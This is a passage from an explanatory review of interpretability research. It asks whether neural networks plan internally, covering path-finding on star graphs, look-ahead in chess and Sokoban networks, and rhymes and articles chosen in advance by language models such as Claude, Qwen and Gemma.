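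In the written version, the model can read its own steps, and training also corrects each one. Other experiments suggest that the correction matters a lot by itself. When Xu and colleagues gradually removed the written steps during training, the small transformer learned to solve six-step graphs with two branches internally. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3 models solved only two or three steps after training on answers alone, but 15 to 18 when training also covered each intermediate step. Their way of counting gives one step fewer than that of Xu and colleagues. The low numbers in the table are thus limits on what models discover from final answers, and a single pass can hold a much longer computation.

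They may also be out of date for the strongest models. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found that a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, performed much better on tasks that need many steps in sequence, such as following a chain of look-ups, again without written reasoning. These tasks didn't use star graphs, so the result can't be added to the table, but it casts doubt on seven steps as the limit for current models.

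### How a trained network finds the path

Correct answers alone don't show whether a network traces back from the target, searches forwards or does something else. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) give the most complete account of such a mechanism in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to write the path from the root of a tree to a chosen leaf. Each tree had 16 nodes, with at most two children per node. After training on 150,000 trees, the model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

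Next-token training worked here, perhaps because the training data naturally contained problems of many depths. Random trees have leaves at many depths, and each further choice along a path is a shallower version of the same problem.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that the network works backwards from the goal:

1. In the first layer, attention copies the start of each link to the position of its end. For the link from D to E, the position that holds E now also contains D.
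2. The first layer also copies the goal to the last position in the text, where the network will choose the next node.
3. In each later layer, an attention head looks for the link that ends at the node most recently found, and copies the start of that link to the last position.

If the goal is F, the second layer finds E, the third finds D, and so on up the tree. Six layers allow five such steps. The search stops when it reaches a child of the current node, and the network writes that child.

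Probes supported the first step. A probe could read the whole link from the position of its end with an F1 score of 1.00 after the first layer, compared with 0.11 before that layer. Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with a stricter form of patching called causal scrubbing. If a head's output depends only on which node is three links above the goal, it should be interchangeable between any two trees with the same node in that place, even if the trees differ elsewhere. They swapped outputs between such trees, one head at a time, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five links.

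For longer paths, the network also climbs from other nodes in parallel. It stores these partial paths at positions whose content it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them to the main path where they overlap. Replacing the activations at those positions had no effect when the goal was up to four links away, little effect at five, and a significant effect beyond that.

The last two layers add a heuristic that raises the scores of the current node's children and lowers the scores of leaves. This makes the network more likely to choose a child from which the path can continue, which helps when the goal is too many steps away for the network to find the full path.

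Within its range, the backward search is explicit planning, because the network derives its next step from the goal. The preference for children that aren't leaves is closer to approximated planning, because it often gives the right answer without deriving a route to the goal. A single small network uses both, and the distance to the goal determines which one produces the answer.

Saparov and colleagues found that their models had learned a form of doubling instead. Each node's position stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer merges sets that overlap. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same kind of doubling in a theoretical model. Saparov and colleagues reconstructed the computation for 100 test graphs at each look-ahead. They identified the doubling algorithm in 92% to 99% of the graphs for the model with balanced training, and in at most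 5% for an untrained control network. The trained model did not always merge the largest sets available, which may explain why the model trained only on look-aheads up to 12 failed beyond 14.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, the only evidence about the models' mechanism comes from attention. Xu and colleagues measured how much of the small transformer's attention to links fell on the correct branch. Attention spread evenly over $k$ branches would give a share of $1/k$. At depth four, where the model failed, the shares were almost exactly $1/k$: 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches. Where it succeeded with three or more branches, the share was well above $1/k$. With four and five branches, the early layers attended to the target and later layers to links closer and closer to the source. This fits backtracking, but high attention to a link does not prove that the network used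 it as a backtracking algorithm would.

### Whether unused paths stay represented

A network that traces back along one branch never has to compare alternatives, so even a complete account of backtracking wouldn't show that it meets the fourth condition for planning. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used graphs with two correct paths to test whether a network retains information about the one it doesn't take. Each graph also contained an incorrect decoy path, and the three paths shared no intermediate nodes.

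Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Activations contain too many numbers for a direct calculation, so they first used an auxiliary network to compress them into a limited set of codes. They then counted how often each code for the prompt's activations occurred together with each code for a path. They did this for models trained to predict only the next token and for models trained to predict several future tokens at once.

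On paths of four nodes, the prompt's activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy in the next-token models, and 6.3 times as much in the other models. On paths of six nodes, these ratios fell to 1.45 and 1.82. The share of correct paths also fell, from 92% to 60% in the next-token models and from 88% to 85% in the others. The information ratios cover only graphs that the models solved.

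They measured the planning horizon in a similar way, by how much information the activations from the prompt share with the network's state when it writes each later token. In sentences from an artificial grammar, the shared information dropped to about a fifth of its starting value by ten tokens ahead. In path-finding it stayed comparatively high, and on the short paths it was greater for the second intermediate node than for the first. One would expect this if the network starts from the goal, because the second node is next to the goal.

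However, these are correlations between compressed summaries, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not change an activation to see whether the path changed. The network could also carry a trace of the unused path without having compared the two. A network that works back from the goal along every available link would encode both correct paths, and would then need only some arbitrary way to pick one. Both paths were equally correct, so the task gave the network no reason to evaluate them.

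### From graphs to language

Random labels make these experiments convincing evidence of what a transformer can do, because a network can't have memorised the route through a graph it has never seen. But the experiments also leave out much of what language models normally work with. The prompt lists every possible step and names the target. Someone who asks a model to plan a trip provides neither a list of steps nor a precise test of success, so the model has to supply both from what it learned in training.

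Ordinary text also offers cues that star graphs exclude. Xu and colleagues point out that a proof or program may contain local hints that partly remove the need to discover a long strategy. Text also mixes short problems with long ones, as did the data in Saparov and colleagues' successful experiments. For both reasons, experiments that train on answers at a single depth may understate what language models learn from general text. But local hints also let a model succeed without searching, so a correct answer in ordinary language is much weaker evidence of planning than a correct answer on a star graph.

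To bring the task closer to natural language, Saparov and colleagues turned their graphs into sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and asked the models for the next step of a proof. The models learned in much the same way as before, and again had more difficulty as the problems grew. The results therefore probably don't depend on the notation, though the sentences still describe an entire graph of invented facts.

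It is less clear whether a large language model would use the same mechanism. Brinkmann and colleagues represented each node with one token when it starts a link and another when it ends one, which makes links easier to match. They also analysed only prompts that listed the links from the leaves up to the root. They do not claim that models trained on ordinary text find paths this way.

The failures are just as hard to generalize to other tasks. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that next-token training could also damage story-writing, though they note that this would be difficult to test. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that depends on the backstory, so its author has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model that sees all the earlier text during training can learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to plan for them.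 It might then invent conflicts at random and contrive resolutions for them.

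## Look-ahead in networks that play chess and Sokoban

Chess is much richer than a star graph, but in both, the best next step often depends on later steps, and researchers can find out what the correct continuation is. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) points out that the legal moves in a position form a finite list and that a strong chess engine can check the network's choice. Researchers can't check the next sentence of a story this way.

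*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which White moves a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Without the rook move, White has lost a knight for nothing. A network that plays the knight move has either taken the rook move into account or learned that sacrifices tend to work in positions like this one.

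### Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues looked for such later moves inside Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that tries out sequences of moves. They studied only the network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters that proposes a move in one forward pass. Its tokens are the 64 squares of the board, and each square can attend to all the others. The network scores a move using only the final vectors of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that it might also store future moves on the squares those moves involve.

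To find positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with a single winning move. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, or if Leela gave any of them less than 50%. They also required the opponent's reply to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained. Because of this selection, the results apply to positions where look-ahead is especially likely, not to chess in general.

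For activation patching, they made a second version of each puzzle with one small change, such as an extra pawn. The change had to lower Leela's odds of playing the winning move while hardly affecting the weak network. They then patched activations from the altered version into Leela's run on the original puzzle, one square at a time. In the example, the rook move to h4 is the third move, counting both sides. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

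Attention heads may carry this information between squares. One head in layer 12 often moves it from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight that links those two squares to zero, one of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other heads link squares that one type of piece, such as a rook, can move between. Jenner and colleagues took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from reading the square where it lands. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles, which suggests that the network also computes what the piece could do from that square.

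A probe that started from the first move's landing square read the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of the network with random weights.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square had some effect in most types of puzzle. Probes read the seventh move poorly, though better than on a random network, and it appears to be close to the limit of how far ahead the network looks. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the player had just moved, and when the line ended in checkmate. It responded to the same pattern whether the pattern began at the first move or the third, as expected from a general rule for passing information back along a line.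 Cruz could not determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good lines. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. This is close to the test for the fourth condition, the comparison of alternatives. But the probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so anything that weakens one line automatically favours the other. Leela may score the lines separately and compare them only when it converts the scores to probabilities.

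*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also reports results that fit separate scoring. The researchers split a newer Leela network into features and took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two preferred moves. On average, only 7% of the combined set was shared by both moves, and the overlap was below 2% when the network strongly preferred one move.

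Lin and colleagues studied one position in which White could give checkmate at once with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, less than it gave a pawn capture. They then switched on a feature that marks squares defended by an enemy rook, applying it to the queen's landing square as if the rook could take the queen there. The probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. In this position, at least, the network's choice depended on whether the move would work, though the experiment tested only a single reply.

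A network can also find the right line and then play a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move Leela would play after each layer if later layers added nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Probes could still read the third move in these puzzles, and patching showed that it was causally important, much as in the solved puzzles.

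In 87% of these puzzles, the winning line involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had missed. In Leela, then, a learned preference for safe moves can override the correct answer even after look-ahead has found it. The network Brinkmann and colleagues studied also combined search with a heuristic, but its heuristic helped where the search fell short.

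### Strong play by imitating an engine

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to imitate the results of search by Stockfish 16, a chess engine that examines many possible sequences of moves. They used the engine to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion estimates. Their largest network, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, a program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction, without trying out any sequences of moves.

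In fast games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, compared with 99.8% for Stockfish. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the network's training data, so it could not have memorised most of the answers.

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned an approximation of Stockfish's search-based method of evaluation. "Amortized" in their title means that the computation-heavy search takes place in advance, when they prepare the training data. The network could reproduce the results of that search by working out the next few moves internally, or by learning that certain arrangements of pieces usually receive a high estimate. Two networks that reproduced the results equally well, one by each method, would choose the same moves and earn the same rating.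 Testing a network on new positions doesn't settle which method it uses, because new positions still contain familiar arrangements.

Jenner and colleagues describe Leela and the network trained by Ruoss and colleagues as similar in architecture and roughly equal in strength, and they suggest that the second network may look ahead too. Both networks learned from the results of searches. The evidence that Leela looks ahead comes from patching and ablation, whereas Ruoss and colleagues measured only how well their network plays.

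The network's failures also don't show how it chooses moves. In winning positions, it sometimes switched between different ways to win and made no progress. Even a network that calculated every line correctly could do this, because the training data scored every forced checkmate as 100%, whether it took three moves or five, and so gave it no reason to prefer the faster win. The network also had no record of which plan it had been following.

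### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed account of planning in a game-playing network comes from studies of Sokoban, a game in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The agent can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agents in these studies are recurrent convolutional networks, not transformers. *Convolutional* means each layer updates a square mainly from its immediate neighbours and uses the same weights everywhere on the board. *Recurrent* means the network runs its layers repeatedly and keeps its activations from one move to the next. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced this design, which has no built-in planning algorithm and relies on training with rewards to produce one.

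Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's activations to predict whether it would push a box off each square, and in which direction. The predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. To test whether the agent uses these routes, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and point the first step along the long one. With edits to the third layer, the agent pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% when they used random vectors of similar size.

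Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that researchers can read the network's plan without a probe. The network's state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers the size of the board, and 59 of them store parts of planned routes. For example, a high value in one of the "right" channels means that the player will push a box on that square to the right. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous move cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

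The weights also show how the network builds a plan:

1. It marks possible pushes next to the boxes and next to the targets.
2. Repeated computation extends these marks square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a route also carry these values back along it, which erases the route and lets another take its place.
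4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.

To test the last step, Taufeeque and colleagues used a level with two equally good routes. When they cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they trained separately.

Because the plan carries over between moves, extra time can improve it. In an earlier paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) made the agent wait six steps before its first move, which raised its success rate by 4.7%. The benefit was larger on levels with longer solutions. Bush and colleagues found that the plan they decoded with probes became more accurate during such waiting. The agent also sometimes gains time on its own by walking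 in circles before a push it can't undo. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times.

In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and select the one with the highest value, because they found no representation of a plan's value. In their later paper, they found competing routes and suggested that a route's activation strength works somewhat like a value, though it does not encode the route's length. The agent tends to take shorter routes because they connect a box to a target before a longer route is complete.

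### The five conditions applied

| Condition | Leela's transformer | Transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues | Sokoban agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Future content is readable | yes, but only weakly by the seventh move | not tested | yes, about 50 steps ahead |
| 2. It causes the later output | cannot apply across moves | not tested | yes |
| 3. It shapes earlier output | yes | not tested | yes |
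| 4. The network compares alternatives | partial evidence | a program compares the final scores | yes, in a simple form |
| 5. Subgoals govern lower-level steps | not tested | not tested | not shown |

The second condition fits Leela badly because the network starts afresh at every move. When it moves the rook, it no longer has anything it computed about that move while choosing the knight move. The Sokoban agent, however, stores its planned pushes until it carries them out. These pushes also affect the steps before them, since the agent can push a box to the right only from the box's left side. When Bush and colleagues changed a planned push, the agent also had to change its walk towards the box.

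The Sokoban agent meets the fourth condition in the sense that it chooses an open route over a blocked one, but there is little sign that it compares how good two workable routes would be. For the fifth condition, a candidate subgoal is "put this box on that target", which would govern a whole series of pushes. When Taufeeque and colleagues, in their earlier paper, used a probe for the next target to edit the activations, the agent's action changed as intended in only 4.6% of cases on average.

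No transformer study has yet matched the Sokoban evidence on how a network rejects a failing plan and replaces it. Brinkmann and colleagues traced a backward search through a transformer, but their trees had only one route to each goal, so the network had no failing routes to reject. In Leela, researchers have found future moves and signs of parallel lines, but not the computation that extends a line, detects that it fails and switches to another. The Sokoban agent can spread that computation over many moves, whereas Leela's network has to finish within 15 layers.

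## Words chosen in advance: rhymes, articles and answers in language models

Ordinary prose rarely has a single correct continuation, as a chess puzzle does, but rhyme and grammatical agreement narrow the choice of some words. The second line of a couplet has to end on a particular sound, and the word after "an" has to begin with a vowel sound. Researchers know roughly which later word to look for, so they can test whether it affects the words before it.

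### Reading the next few words

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how much a single activation vector in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, reveals about tokens beyond the next one. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the vector at "in", inserted it into a run on an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the model now produced the same continuation.

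A prompt optimised to recover later tokens, such as "York", did so more than 48% of the time from the best layers. A table of common word pairs, which can guess "York" after "New", was right 20.1% of the time. The prompt's accuracy was 95% when the model gave its next token a probability above 90%, and 26% when that probability was below 30%. Much of what the prompt recovers may therefore be text that is almost settled already, such as the rest of a name.

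A vector can contain information about a later token for two reasons. The network may have computed the information for later use, without needing it to predict the present token, or it may have needed it for the present token anyway. For example, to predict "New", GPT-J has to identify the place as New York, so the vector already contains information about "York". *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) drew this distinction. According to Nainani and colleagues, the paper found little information about future tokens in small models and a modest amount in larger ones.

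The distinction doesn't match the one between forward and backward planning. In the "accountant" example, the model needs the later word to choose the present token, "an", so it hasn't computed that word only for later use. Hanna and Ameisen still count the case as planning.

### The rabbit couplet

Most later work responds to an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how the company's researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it replied with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme with the first and make sense of the carrot. The researchers expected the model to write word by word and deal with the rhyme at the end, with one pathway for the sound and another for the meaning.

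They traced the word "rabbit" back through the network with feature circuits. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then changed the features at that position and let the model write the line again:

1. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit".
2. When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

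The words in the middle changed too. "Like a starving" leads up to an animal, and "a powerful" leads up to a habit. This couplet meets the first three conditions for planning because the later word could be read in advance, caused the ending and shaped the words before it.

Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that the intervention in the Anthropic work had no effect at any other position, and that in a sample of 25 poems the added word appeared in the new line 70% of the time. But Anthropic's researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned in the others, or the tools may have missed the features. Anthropic also cautions that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

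Nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment on the same model, because its weights are not public. By 2026 researchers had also intervened on couplets in a newer Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but most follow-up tests used open models.

### Articles and short answers

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same mechanism over a much shorter distance. They gave Qwen-3 models descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is" and checked whether the next word was "a" or "an". Of the 458 descriptions, 105 required "an". Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" for more than 80% of the descriptions that required it.

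In a similar task about subtraction, models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog was left, but sometimes failed to use that answer when choosing the verb and wrote "there are 1 dog".

In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they activated other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features for the planned noun by five made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Multiplying random features didn't help. Zeroing or multiplying the noun's features had little effect on the article when the noun takes "a", probably because "a" is far more common and the model writes it by default.

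Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the noun features raise the score of "an" only because the vectors for "accountant" and "an" are similar. They boosted the noun features while keeping all other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, and boosting now did harm as often as good, so part of the original effect must pass through the intermediate "say an" features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the model also chooses "is" in "there is 1 dog left", where this explanation is much less plausible. Even so, the results are compatible with approximated planning.

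Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote questions for pairs of nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and steered each model towards the other noun near the end of the question. In every model, steering made the other noun more frequent and shifted the choice between "a" and "an" to match. But on questions that strongly suggested one noun, the steered noun appeared much less often than when the question itself called for it. The models probably hold information about the answer at several positions, and steering changed only one.

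One of their smaller tests separates the planned answer from the verb that agrees with it. The prompt says that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the answer begins "Now there". When the researchers steered Gemma3 27B, an open model from Google, towards the answer 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. This prompt was unusually responsive to steering. Across the test questions, steering produced the target number in at most 9% of cases.

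### Couplets in open models

A rhyme word comes about eight tokens after the line break, whereas a noun comes directly after its article. Hanna and Ameisen tested models over this longer distance with 985 first lines. The largest Qwen-3 model they tested wrote a second line with an exact rhyme for about 60% of them.

The circuits behind the successful rhymes looked different from the one in Claude. The model usually wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. Only near its end did features marking that a line is about to end make the model attend to the end of the first line, where it picked up the sound it had to match.

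They also weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which they define as forward planning. To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from second lines written with and without steering, then steered the model towards the new sound and had it supply the missing word. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both versions, so the words it had written under steering did little to prepare for that rhyme.

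Some short phrases were an exception. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular word such as "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen activated such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes produced the whole phrase.

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion from a similar experiment. They used ten rhyme sounds with 105 first lines each, and steered 23 models at the last word of the first line. This changed the rhyme in every model. In all but the weakest, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the models rhymed correctly without it. In their gap test, which removed the first line and the final word, all the models produced the original sound more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new sound almost as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

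The two gap tests differ in whether they keep the first line. Hanna and Ameisen left it in place, so the model could still get the sound from there at the last moment, and any small help from the middle words would hardly show. Maar and colleagues removed that line, so their test can detect weak preparation that makes little difference in normal use.

It can also pick up a shared topic. A first line that ends in "night" makes a second line about darkness more likely, and "light" fits well there even if the writer ignores the rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but a vector averaged over lines that end in "-ight" may still carry some of their topics along with the sound.

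Both studies suggest that most preparation happens late in the line. Maar and colleagues examined Gemma2 9B, which normally follows a line about a house of "reddish brick" with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When they steered it towards words like "rain", the ending "sun and rain" became more likely than "every trick". In four couplets, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect on the choice between the two endings. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the output only near the end of the second line. "Sun and" prepares for "rain" over only two words, much like "in the night" in Qwen-3.

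### The last word and the line break

Steering at the last word of the first line is weak evidence of planning. In the lower layers, changing the vector at "fright" is much like replacing "fright" with another word. A model that chose its rhyme at the last possible moment would still attend to the altered word and rhyme with it. To show that the model has prepared for the rhyme, an intervention needs to work at a later position, such as the line break. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

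Ma and Rui compared probes at the line break with probes at the first word of the second line in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break. They did so better than at the first word of the second line, where simple accumulation of context should have left at least as much information. This advantage appeared in Gemma models of every size, but was clear only in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

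They then used five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one line into the other. Each pair gave 20 completions per layer. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activation at the last word worked well in the early layers but lost its effect around layer 30. Replacing the activation at the line break began to work at about the same depth and worked best at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of completions to the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The rate varied from 40% to 90% across the five pairs.

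In every other model, patching the line break had almost no effect. This includes Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though the rhyme could be read from their line breaks. These models apparently took the rhyme from the original word instead.

Ma and Rui traced the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30, which carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching any one head had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the last word had almost none. Patching all five redirected 46% of completions. A stricter test, which transferred only what the heads had read from the last word, redirected 57%, close to the 63% from patching the whole activation. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. Because the experiment used only five prompt pairs, it is uncertain whether the same heads would matter for other rhymes.

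Patching also doesn't show that the model normally depends on the line break. Maar and colleagues stopped later positions in Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed well when only one was blocked, but not when both were. This suggests that the line break is one of two sources for the rhyme, and that either is enough.

### Two smaller models

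Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which replied with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no features anywhere in the line that met their criteria for planning. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". They call this improvisation. The result comes from a single prompt, but it shows that a model can find a fitting rhyme for this line without the mechanism Anthropic found.

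The same model did appear to plan when it wrote code. Among 60 simple Python tasks that it had solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not assign the other 36 to either. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item, which Python calls item 1. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that comes several tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, left out the sorting rule and failed the test.

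The earliest feature in this example is in the network's first layer, at the word "sorted". The network has done very little computation by then, so the feature looks more like a learned association between sorting and "1" than a step the model derived from the task. The case meets the criteria of Nainani and colleagues, but it fits approximated planning better than explicit planning.

Jacopin suppressed the features for the natural rhyme in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and added a feature for another word. In one four-line poem that called for a rhyme with "about", adding the feature for "around" at the final token of the prompt raised the word's probability from about one in 20 million to 46%. Adding it at any earlier position hardly changed the probability. The first version of the paper presented this as replicating Anthropic's planning site in open models.

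A correction in July 2026 withdrew that interpretation. The intervention had worked at the last token before the rhyme word, whereas Anthropic's had worked at the line break, and further tests showed that the line break has no causal effect in these two models. The replication still shows that the intervention works at one position only, but because that position is directly before the rhyme word, the result is compatible with improvisation.

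The correction also narrowed other claims. The original said that researchers need transcoders to observe rhyme planning. Maar and colleagues changed rhymes with simple steering vectors, so the claim now covers only the six alternatives Jacopin tried. The idea that a model needs more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme is now a hypothesis based on two models. The correction also identifies an error in an analysis of which features were active, though none of the causal results depended on it.

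The paper's main claim is that transformers commit to a decision early and that no later layer corrects it. Adding a contradictory feature in later layers did not change the rhyme. But Jacopin acknowledges that this may be a general property of the residual stream, in which later layers tend to refine a strong signal and seldom reverse it.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Where the researchers intervened on couplets | Result |
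|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | line break | the rhyme and the words before it change |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | end of the first line | the rhyme changes, but the words before it hardly prepare for it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, up to 32B | last word and line break | the last word works in all models, the line break mainly in two |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | all positions in one couplet | no planning |
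| Ma and Rui | 14 open models, up to 70B | last word and line break | the line break works only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B | all positions in the prompt | only the token before the rhyme word works |

Most of these results are compatible. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Ma and Rui find a planning site in only one model. But in both studies, most open models can take the rhyme from the last word, and Gemma 3 27B can also take it from the line break. The two groups disagree mainly about what counts as planning.

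Another difference is that Anthropic's interventions changed features for whole words, while most of the tests on open models changed a sound. In Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen even found separate features for a rhyme's vowel and its final consonant. A writer can lead up to "rabbit" with "like a starving", but can do little to prepare for an ending when all that is settled is that it must rhyme with "-ayed". This may partly explain why backward planning looks so weak in open models.

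Maar and colleagues tried to steer two models towards one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". They could change the word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B, less than when they steered towards sounds. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models.

Model size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B but doesn't seem to use its line break. Ma and Rui leave open whether architecture or training is responsible. Differences in tools may also contribute. Anthropic's transcoder had 30 million features, compared with at most 2.5 million in Jacopin's study, and a smaller set may have no feature for a particular word.

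Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing, which also hindered learning on star graphs, does little to train language models to plan backwards. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway. A model trained on its own output, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from its mistakes and might learn to plan more.

### A horizon of one line

The rabbit couplet shows that a model trained to predict the next token can choose a word several tokens ahead and adapt a line to it, which refutes the view that such models must improvise every word. But choosing a word ahead is easier in a couplet than in most writing, because the first line supplies the sound and the form determines roughly where the rhyme must go. The model only has to find a word that fits, without setting a goal of its own or working out several steps in the right order.

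These experiments don't show how far ahead a model can plan, because the couplet ends at the rhyme. A poem in which alternate lines rhyme would be a harder test, because the model would have to keep the third line's rhyme in reserve while writing the second line and prevent it from affecting that line. Researchers have also decoded the topic of a coming paragraph from activations, but a readable topic meets only the first condition.

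There is some evidence that models represent more than one possible target at once. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together in Claude, and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude used "habit" instead. Nainani and colleagues saw competing targets in the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning (training to follow requests). In a task about a mathematical formula, it had features for a "2" that belonged to the correct formula and for a minus sign that belonged to a wrong one. The model normally wrote the wrong formula, but it wrote the correct one when they suppressed the minus sign features.

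In both cases, the candidates compete, but there is no evidence that the model compares what would follow from each. To test the fourth condition, researchers could change the first line to mention that there are no animals for miles around. If the model represents the consequences of choosing "rabbit", features for the word's poor fit should appear at the line break, and removing those features should make the model choose "rabbit" again.

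## Evidence for subgoals and nested levels of planning

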